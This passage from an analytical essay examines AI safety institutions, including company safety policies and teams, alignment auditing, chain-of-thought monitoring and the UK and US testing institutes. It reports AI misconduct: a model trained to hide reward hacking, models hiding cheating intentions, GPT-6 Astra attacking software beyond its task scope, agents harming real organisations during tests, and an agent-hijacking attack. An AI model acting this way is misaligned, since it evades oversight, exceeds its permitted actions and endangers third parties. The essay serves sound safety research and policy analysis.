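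Checks on whether companies follow their own policies have so far been limited. Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported, among other lapses, that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that the tests in one area were not designed to give the safety margin the policy required. It then relaxed both rules. The current policy calls for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, so a company could pass every year while publishing Risk Reports that reach the wrong conclusion. Mowshowitz has found Anthropic's reports revealing, but thinks a less careful company could easily game them.

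Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz discusses, objects that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic uses this framework to meet its legal duties, so a regulator who checks whether Anthropic follows it will not necessarily be checking whether Anthropic follows the RSP.

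### What would settle it

Anthropic could settle much of the argument about ASL-3 by releasing dated internal records. The policy deserves most of the credit if managers asked for staff and computing power in 2024 because of an RSP deadline, and other managers had previously turned down the same requests, but little if the classifier project already had its budget for commercial reasons. Records showing that the company postponed launches because the classifiers were not ready would be even more persuasive, since postponing a launch costs money.

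Companies that adopted policies late could provide a second test. An outside group would need to try the same jailbreaks on models of similar ability from each company, before and after the company adopted its policy. If a company's safeguards improved when it adopted the policy, even though its models had already been dangerous for some time, that would be good evidence that the policy changed its conduct. Safeguards that improved only when the models became dangerous, or after a public incident, would be evidence against this.

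Until February 2026, Anthropic's teams worked under a rule that they might have to pause if they missed a safety target. They now work towards public goals with no such penalty, which gives some evidence of whether the threat of a pause was needed. The first results are encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027, but reported success in October 2026. However, Anthropic graded the result itself, and better automated testing is commercially useful to it. A much better test would be a goal that is expensive, has no commercial use and comes due in the same month as a major launch.

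## Whether company safety teams lasted and their work was used

A company safety team can leave behind a working organisation, methods that others can use, or both. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted only ten months, but in 2026 researchers at Anthropic, including two former members of the team, were still working on its central problem.

### The Superalignment team

The team planned to control AI systems smarter than people by building an automated alignment researcher, a system roughly as good at safety research as a person, and running it on a very large scale. OpenAI also planned to train misaligned models on purpose and check whether its methods caught them.

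The team never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to half a dozen anonymous people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024). It drew on the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. If the sources are right, the pledge was too vague for the team to enforce.

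Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike publicly complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of its safety culture (Adnkronos, *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*). He joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a new company.

The team's best-known paper was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues. Nobody can yet practise supervising an AI much smarter than people, so they had a weak model supervise a strong one. The weak model labels some examples, making mistakes, and the strong model trains on the labels. If the strong model only copies its teacher, it learns the mistakes too. The researchers measured how far it did better:

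(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best accuracy is 80%, the result is 0.75.

Leike and Kirchner returned to this problem at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe giving it to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic announced the result in *Automated Alignment Researchers* in April 2026, 33 months after OpenAI had set its own team a four-year deadline.

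That is impressive but far from a solution to the original problem. The agents worked with small models, and unlimited submissions made the score easier to game. One of their two most promising methods worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried another top method on Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which could have been noise.

Work on the team's research problem therefore continued after the team ended. But two former members helped with that work, so the case provides little evidence about whether outsiders would have taken up the problem from the published paper.

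### Later changes at OpenAI

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly since then. In September 2024 it created a Mission Alignment team to promote its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. A month later it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the Mission Alignment team closed in early 2026 and that its seven employees moved elsewhere in the company.

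OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the tests behind the company's capability thresholds. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, led it for less than a year before OpenAI moved him to work on reasoning in mid-2024. In 2026 its head was Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic that February.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who ran both research and safety, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team in July as part of a restructuring, and that senior staff would handle biological and cyber risks from separate teams (summarised in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

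OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat that it still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement who all reported to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The two accounts may describe much the same arrangement, since both have specialists working on separate risks, but they disagree about whether a central team remained.

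Weeks after the reported closure, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical and limited access to it, so the company could still apply its framework. A more stable team might have applied it better, but this is hard to judge from outside OpenAI.

Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and publicly called the company's culture broken. The same month Madry, who had left in May, returned to work on safety with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. He said he came back because AI progress had entered a new phase in which safety had to become a central priority. OpenAI regained his experience, but a company can't rely on former staff coming back to preserve its knowledge.

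### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's alignment researchers have worked with fewer visible interruptions. Their *Alignment Science Blog* lists regular research in 2026, including a way to search for types of ordinary question that make a model act out of character. The company has also lost people, including Scandinaro and Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September with a public warning that AI could wipe out humanity.

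Google DeepMind's researchers also kept publishing. In 2025 Irpan, Turner, Kurzeja and colleagues there proposed consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a request includes added flattery or a jailbreak. A year later, Anthropic's researchers were discussing the method and evidence that it can reinforce bad tendencies a model already has. Publication shows that a team still exists, but it is much weaker evidence that the people who build products listen to it.

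Having stable safety teams probably helped Anthropic turn research into routine testing. The teams could try a method on an experimental model and soon use it on a commercial one, without first persuading another company to adopt it. But, as with Anthropic's scaling policy, the founders' priorities may explain both the stable teams and the faster uptake.

Losing a team also harms the field less than it harms the company. Leike and Kirchner took their experience to Anthropic. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at UK AISI, later worked on safety at OpenAI. These moves are examples of Ord's growth effect.

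### Alignment auditing

An alignment audit looks for aims or behaviour that a model's developer did not intend. Auditors of a real model don't know in advance what there is to find, so if they find nothing, the model may be fine or they may have missed something.

In March 2025 Anthropic created a test with a known answer, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues. The researchers gave a language model documents about supposed flaws in a reward model, the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws and hide that it was doing so. It also exploited flaws that it had only read about.

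Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden aim, and three found it. Those three questioned the model, searched its training data, and used interpretability tools to look for concepts inside it. The fourth team could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, and it failed. Access is a plausible explanation for the difference, but results from only four teams are weak evidence for it. The test may also have been easier than a real audit, because the training data contained documents describing the model's flaws. If a model developed an unwanted aim by accident, its training data might not contain such documents.

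Anthropic included an alignment assessment in the system card for Claude Opus 4 two months later. Its testers found that early versions of the model were too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, and Anthropic changed the training before release. Anthropic clearly used the testers' findings, though ordinary testing might have caught the same fault.

Anthropic has since automated part of the process. In Petri, a free auditing tool it released in 2025, one model invents a scenario and plays everyone the tested model talks to, and another model grades the conversation. In one version, the grader scores the worst behaviour in the conversation on a ten-point scale. For a jailbreak, 1 means a clear refusal and 8 or more means concrete help with the harmful request.

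By August 2026 Anthropic's researchers were using Petri to compare versions of Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model. The method had gone from an artificial exercise to real models in less than a year and a half. Anthropic calls evaluations like Petri only proxies for real-world misalignment, and an important weakness is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

### The norm on written reasoning

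A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers. People can read these steps for signs that the model is cheating or pursuing the wrong goal. But if training penalises reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. Many safety researchers therefore want companies to judge a model's actions and final answers during training, but not its chain of thought.

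OpenAI adopted a version of this norm when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company said it could not train users' preferences or its own content policies into the chain of thought if it wanted to use the reasoning for monitoring. In March 2025 Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues published experimental evidence for the norm in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A model in training had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and a second model could often catch it by reading its reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model for thinking about cheating, it eventually learned to hide its intentions and still cheated.

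Baker and Gao had worked on the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong paper, and Madry was another co-author. Some of the team's members continued doing safety work at OpenAI after the company disbanded the team.

Tomek Korbak and Balesni, who had not yet joined OpenAI, then led a paper asking the industry to preserve this way of monitoring models. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Written reasoning proved useful the next year, when OpenAI's researchers read it to investigate how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

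In September 2026 OpenAI restated a version of the norm. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning people could learn less from reading it. Korbak worked to find the cause of this drop before he left OpenAI, according to an open letter he wrote with his former colleagues (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points to a change in the model's design that lets it do more thinking before it writes each piece of text. If that is right, a company can follow the norm fully and still lose much of what it was meant to protect. Balesni has also warned that companies would severely damage monitoring if they made models much better at thinking without writing.

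During the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Leaving the chain of thought alone during training is a fairly small sacrifice for a company. Avoiding these designs would be a much bigger one, because it could lose customers by giving up a design that makes its models more capable. Pachocki said he was worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody could monitor.

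OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang around the start of October. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the decision. All three dispute this account, deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI agreed with them that preserving monitorability would need a commitment from the whole industry, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI fired them, but the company lost three people who knew monitorability well just as its models were becoming harder to monitor.

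### What automated researchers inherited

Earlier human work might matter less if AI systems can now do safety research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

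For each failure, five agents read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them, and shared the results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours. They competed on a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed, then took the geometric mean of the results (for three benchmarks, the cube root of the product). A method that closed 40%, 40% and 10% of the gaps would score about 25%. A method that did not improve on every benchmark would score zero.

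On all ten failures, the top method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers' chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the small models became worse at following instructions in every case, by around ten points in half of them. These drops were within the margin of error, so they passed the study's check on general ability.

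The researchers also recruited 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison put the humans at a disadvantage, as the researchers acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent that scored zero because one benchmark had not improved could fix the problem and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Many of the people might have done better with even a few attempts.

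In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The agents did not seem to need a person to suggest the next step, but they may still have needed human research, since both groups had read the same survey of it.

The agents still relied heavily on earlier work by people, who had defined the ten failures and built the benchmarks. The benchmarks draw on 29 earlier works, four from 2021 or before, eighteen from 2023 or 2024, and seven from 2025. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, so it helped that different researchers had measured the same failure in different ways.

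The agents' methods also came from human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a method that built on a 2023 paper from Google. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and most used a version that academics had published in 2023. For jailbreaks, the agents used a 2024 discovery about how models represent refusal internally.

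When the researchers removed the literature survey from the sycophancy experiment, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance. The test may also understate how much the agents relied on earlier work, because the underlying model's training data probably included many of the same papers. Removing internet access made no detectable difference.

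In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.

Chen and his co-authors originally called the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the results better. Agents cannot improve a score that nobody knows how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research is also hard for people to check. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with errors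 that neither people nor other agents notice, and a company could wrongly conclude that its model was safe.

Automation makes some earlier work more valuable. A good benchmark that could once guide a few researchers can now guide hundreds of automated experiments. But automation makes a person's ability to suggest the next small improvement less valuable, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers paid people $150. This fits Ord's idea of serial depth, because people had to define and measure these failures before machines could work on them quickly.

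### Whether others would have done the work in time

Company safety teams produced only some of the work behind these benchmarks. Of the 29 works, three have authors from Anthropic's safety teams. One measures sycophancy, and the other two supplied all the benchmarks that agents trained against for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success. Most of the others came from universities, non-profits and other companies.

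Some of that outside work also depended on early safety institutions. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit founded in 2022, co-wrote three of the benchmark papers. In late 2023, OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme for outside research on the Superalignment team's subject. Without the company teams, academics would probably still have produced most of the benchmarks, though perhaps somewhat later.

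The answer differs for the other methods.

| Method | Could outsiders have developed it? | What still depended on a company? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Yes, using small public models | Testing it on the strongest models |
| Alignment auditing | Probably, by planting aims in public models | Access to the weights and training data of commercial models |
| Leaving written reasoning alone | Yes, once public reasoning models appeared in early 2025 | Following the rule in training |

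Academics could probably have come up with most of the ideas, but months or a few years later. Even a short delay could have mattered for written reasoning, because companies were deciding how to train their first reasoning models in 2024 and 2025. An established team that could test a new model before release and get its training changed would have been harder to replace with later hires.

A better version of the automated-researcher study could measure how much the agents benefited from earlier work. Researchers could give some agents only benchmarks and papers from before 2023, give others everything except work by company safety teams, and repeat each condition many times. Ideally, the underlying models would not have been trained on the withheld papers either. If the agents still did almost as well on new tests, the withheld work would have saved little time. If they mostly failed, it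 would matter a great deal who had written the withheld papers and whether anyone else had been close to publishing the same work.

Companies would have to provide the evidence on auditing and written reasoning. They could publish which faults their alignment teams found in each model, whether ordinary product testing had already caught them, and what changed before release. They could also run the same monitoring tests on every new model's reasoning and disclose whether a change in training or design had made the reasoning harder to read.

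## Whether government institutes got access to frontier models and kept it

Unlike a company's own safety team, which can start testing a model as soon as it exists, a government institute has to ask the developer for access. Britain and the United States announced their institutes within a week of each other in the autumn of 2023 and gave them much the same design. Both are groups of specialists inside government departments, and they test models that developers share voluntarily, often before release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that the British institute, unlike a regulator, does not approve or ban models. The American institute doesn't have that power either.

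The two have since fared very differently. Their founding dates can't explain why, because they started together.

### Two versions of one design

In June 2023 the British department responsible for AI employed one AI researcher (AISI, 2024). By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. AISI says they spent thousands of hours building tests covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous behaviour, the strength of safeguards and effects on society.

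The two institutes worked closely at first. In April 2024 they agreed to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. Late that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to UK AISI's list of its posts. Beaumont (2025), then director of the British institute, said in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 advanced models.

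The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The British institute therefore gets roughly $80 million, although Britain has no major AI developer of its own.

| | UK AISI | US AISI, later CAISI, then CAISSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
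| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 | Small, with recent departures |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements, plus a voluntary federal testing framework since August 2026 |
| Publications | Eighteen posts between mid-June and the end of October 2026 | Officials told it to stop public reports in June 2026 |
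| Leadership in 2026 | A permanent director | Two directors gone, then an acting one |

Both governments took "safety" out of their institute's name. The British one became the AI Security Institute in 2025, which Beaumont described as part of a move to a more focused remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had put both safety and security in scope from the start. After the change, the institute continued the work that people most feared losing, which was studying models that might pursue aims of their own. It tested an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, examined whether models would sabotage safety research, and built up a £27 million fund for alignment research with its partners. The new name may still have affected what staff worked on in less visible ways.

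### What the British tests found

UK AISI measures hacking ability partly with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended network and takes 32 steps to complete. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in the spring of 2026 and later in 6 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks.

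The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its researchers had planted a way into earlier ranges, but in Zero Energy a model had to find its own. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra still succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

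The test was easier for the models than attacking a real company's network would be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the developers' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and some of Windows' own protections did not work in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models an easier starting position than the institute had intended. The results show that the newest models can do difficult security research alone, but not that a criminal could use the public versions to break into a well-defended business.

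UK AISI had more experience with such tests than almost anyone, yet its forecast was badly wrong. Someone designing a cyber threshold in 2023 would have been even less likely to guess right. The institute still got a useful result despite the wrong forecast. It already had people who could build a harder range after models finished the old one, and it plans a new version of Zero Energy with stricter isolation and two starting points.

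Some of its most worrying results concern what models do unasked. In a simulated security exercise, GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task. It completed a *supply-chain attack*, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often sent a request for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

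When the researchers rewrote the instructions to clarify what was in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. OpenAI's cyber filters, which are meant to block this, were off. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, and the institute considers this possibility the main weakness of the result. So 29.2% is a poor guide to how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, though the rise from one model to the next is harder to dismiss.

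OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no threshold for this kind of behaviour. UK AISI could test for it without first rewriting a policy, because its founders had given it a broad mandate and let its staff choose the tests.

### What changed because of the tests

The clearest repair that a company has described involves the American institute, CAISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT agent, the first system that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology. CAISI's staff had early access, which helped them understand how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws, but at first thought that other protections would stop an attacker from using either one.

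They got past those protections by combining the flaws with *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker takes control of an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI presents the episode as an example of outside testers helping it find and fix flaws.

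This is good evidence of uptake because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate how vulnerable its own product had been, though it did have a reason to show governments that voluntary cooperation works. The case also shows what an established team can add, since finding the attack took people who understood both ordinary computer security and AI agents, and the institute had existed for 20 months by then.

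UK AISI's main contribution has been to biological safeguards. Beaumont says the institute's joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. OpenAI also credits this kind of joint testing with strengthening its safeguards. The institute's own timings showed that the safeguards later became much harder to break. But the companies were also working hard on the problem, so nobody outside them can say how much of the improvement came from the institute's reports.

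The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* makes a bolder claim, that the institute's findings help companies decide how to deploy their models. GPT-6 Astra could have provided an example, but the institute's published findings don't show one. UK AISI tested the model before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026, and published its findings about unrequested attacks on 28 September. It noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards were designed to block such behaviour, but OpenAI already had those safeguards and did not add them in response to the findings. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month over a similar problem, but press reports credit the company's own tests.

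In these accounts, companies responded to the institutes' findings by fixing specific faults, but none describes a company postponing a release because of those findings. The fixes are valuable, but much less than the founders of a pre-deployment testing body might have hoped for.

The British government has acted on the findings. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told British organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they could not monitor or update them properly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre's Peter Haigh admitted none of this advice was new but said the urgency was. The NCSC had helped review the range's security, so it did not have to rely on outsiders to judge how hard the test was. A private evaluator with the same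 result would probably have found it harder to get a same-day response from a national agency.

### The institute's own accident

On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, AI agents had taken action against real people and organisations on the internet without being instructed to. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

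The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what a capable attacker might do with the models. It had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its monitoring was also too general to catch the problem as it happened.

Critics of early institutions have said little about this kind of nearsightedness. The institute chose its working habits when models were weaker, and kept those habits after they had become unsafe. It had good reasons to reconsider them. In April it had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes, the sealed environments used for tests, worked out which organisation was running the test. A week before the incident it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. After two and a half years of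 testing, its staff knew a great deal about what agents might do, but they still left the internet connection open.

UK AISI corrected the mistake fairly quickly. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing by 1 October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute has tightened internet access, introduced monitoring of tests as they run and changed how it designs them, with help from the NCSC. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. It also learned from the accident, concluding from the GPT-6 Astra simulations that information about earlier incidents is valuable for assessing how models behave.

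Developers now ask more of the people who test their models. At the end of August, Anthropic began requiring outside organisations that test models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate those models from the internet by default, check the system's security first and monitor the model throughout, according to Dey in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. Anthropic was responding mainly to faults in a private evaluator's test environment, but under such rules a government institute can also lose access through carelessness, as well as by falling out of favour.

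### How Britain lost a model and won back access

In September 2026 Henry de Zoete, who now directs UK AISI, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made the model available only to a group of American organisations. Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. An American official said in the report, which Mint summarises in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

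A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. It is uncertain how much access the institute lost, because ministers never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1, and only weeks earlier the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release.

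American officials reasonably wanted to protect American systems before sharing a model that can find unknown security flaws, since such a model endangers anyone who hasn't yet fixed them. But a rule that America tests first could still ruin pre-deployment testing in Britain. If American officials use most of the short time before release, British testers may not receive the model until the public does.

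The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express reports that he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but gave no full list. The announcement therefore did not show whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. By December the institute had been able to run GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, so OpenAI, at least, was cooperating closely.

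The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit. The institute's record probably helped, because ministers are unlikely to ask Washington for favours on behalf of a body whose work they do not value. But diplomacy seems to have restored access, and it can fail next time. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

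### How the American institute lost its independence

The American institute still had access to models, but by the end of 2026 outsiders could see very little of what it learned from them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) after Donald Trump returned to office. It continued its work, and in 2025 it published a comparison that found DeepSeek's models much easier to jailbreak than American ones. In April 2026, the White House asked a new director, who had previously worked at Anthropic, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the institute's parent body became acting director.

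In May the White House had the institute withdraw an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order, though testing continued in private.

The order set up a separate system for measuring models' hacking abilities. The tests are classified, so the public cannot judge whether they are any good. Participation is voluntary, but companies that take part may have to give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to approved partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise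 to catch mistakes, and proposes bringing in government-funded research centres that do not depend on developers for money. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline.

By October the institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* said they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios to help run the institute.

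In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the institute had stopped publishing its research. The claim about reporting lines comes from two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The Information's anonymous source was a current White House official, so the two stories support each other to some extent.

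One argument for the change is that an institute close to the president may get more money and attention. A White House official also told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Some findings about hacking should also stay secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals. But UK AISI has published its results on hacking, including their limitations, without explaining how to repeat the attacks. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out if it did.

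Some of the institute's work still reached the public through partners. UK AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, the month after the order to stop. In the autumn Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the institute. The questions concern work that could be harmless or dangerous depending on how it is used. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale and the institute began this work in February 2025, after contacts dating back to the institute's first days under President Biden.

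### Whether the expertise outlasted the politics

Britain's institute has so far survived a new name, a change of director, an embarrassing accident and a dispute with Washington, and it is still publishing difficult results. Rishi Sunak founded it, and three years later Andy Burnham was promoting it at the United Nations as prime minister.

The British government took 13 months to go from founding its taskforce in April 2023 to having more than 30 technical researchers. If it had waited until Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and then moved at the same speed, it would have reached that size around June 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had already finished The Last Ones, and it would have had no earlier results to compare with the new ones. A later institute might have recruited faster from a larger field, but the field had grown partly because of the institutes and evaluators founded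 in 2023. It might equally have struggled to hire at all, because companies were competing much harder for the same people.

The American record is more mixed. The institute still had skilled staff testing models in 2026, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve its powers, arguing that the testers were sophisticated and knew the leading companies well. OpenAI has its own interests, since it may prefer civilian testers it knows to security officials who could delay a release, but its praise is still some evidence that the institute had built up expertise. However, the institute could not keep a permanent director or control over its own publications.

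Money may explain part of the difference, but politics probably explains more. British governments of both main parties have treated the institute as a source of national influence, while the Trump administration inherited its institute from an opponent. Starting early gave both countries skilled testers but did not protect either institute from its own government. UK AISI also sits inside a department, so a minister who disliked its findings could probably silence it in much the same way.

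### Whether access needed a law

In the dispute of September 2026, a legal right to test would have done little to help Britain's institute get access to Mythos 5.1, the one model it is known to have missed. Parliament could require companies to submit a model for testing before they sell it in Britain, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there, so the law would not have applied to it. Even under a broader law, an American developer that received conflicting instructions from the British and American governments would very likely obey the American one, and could leave the British market if it had to.

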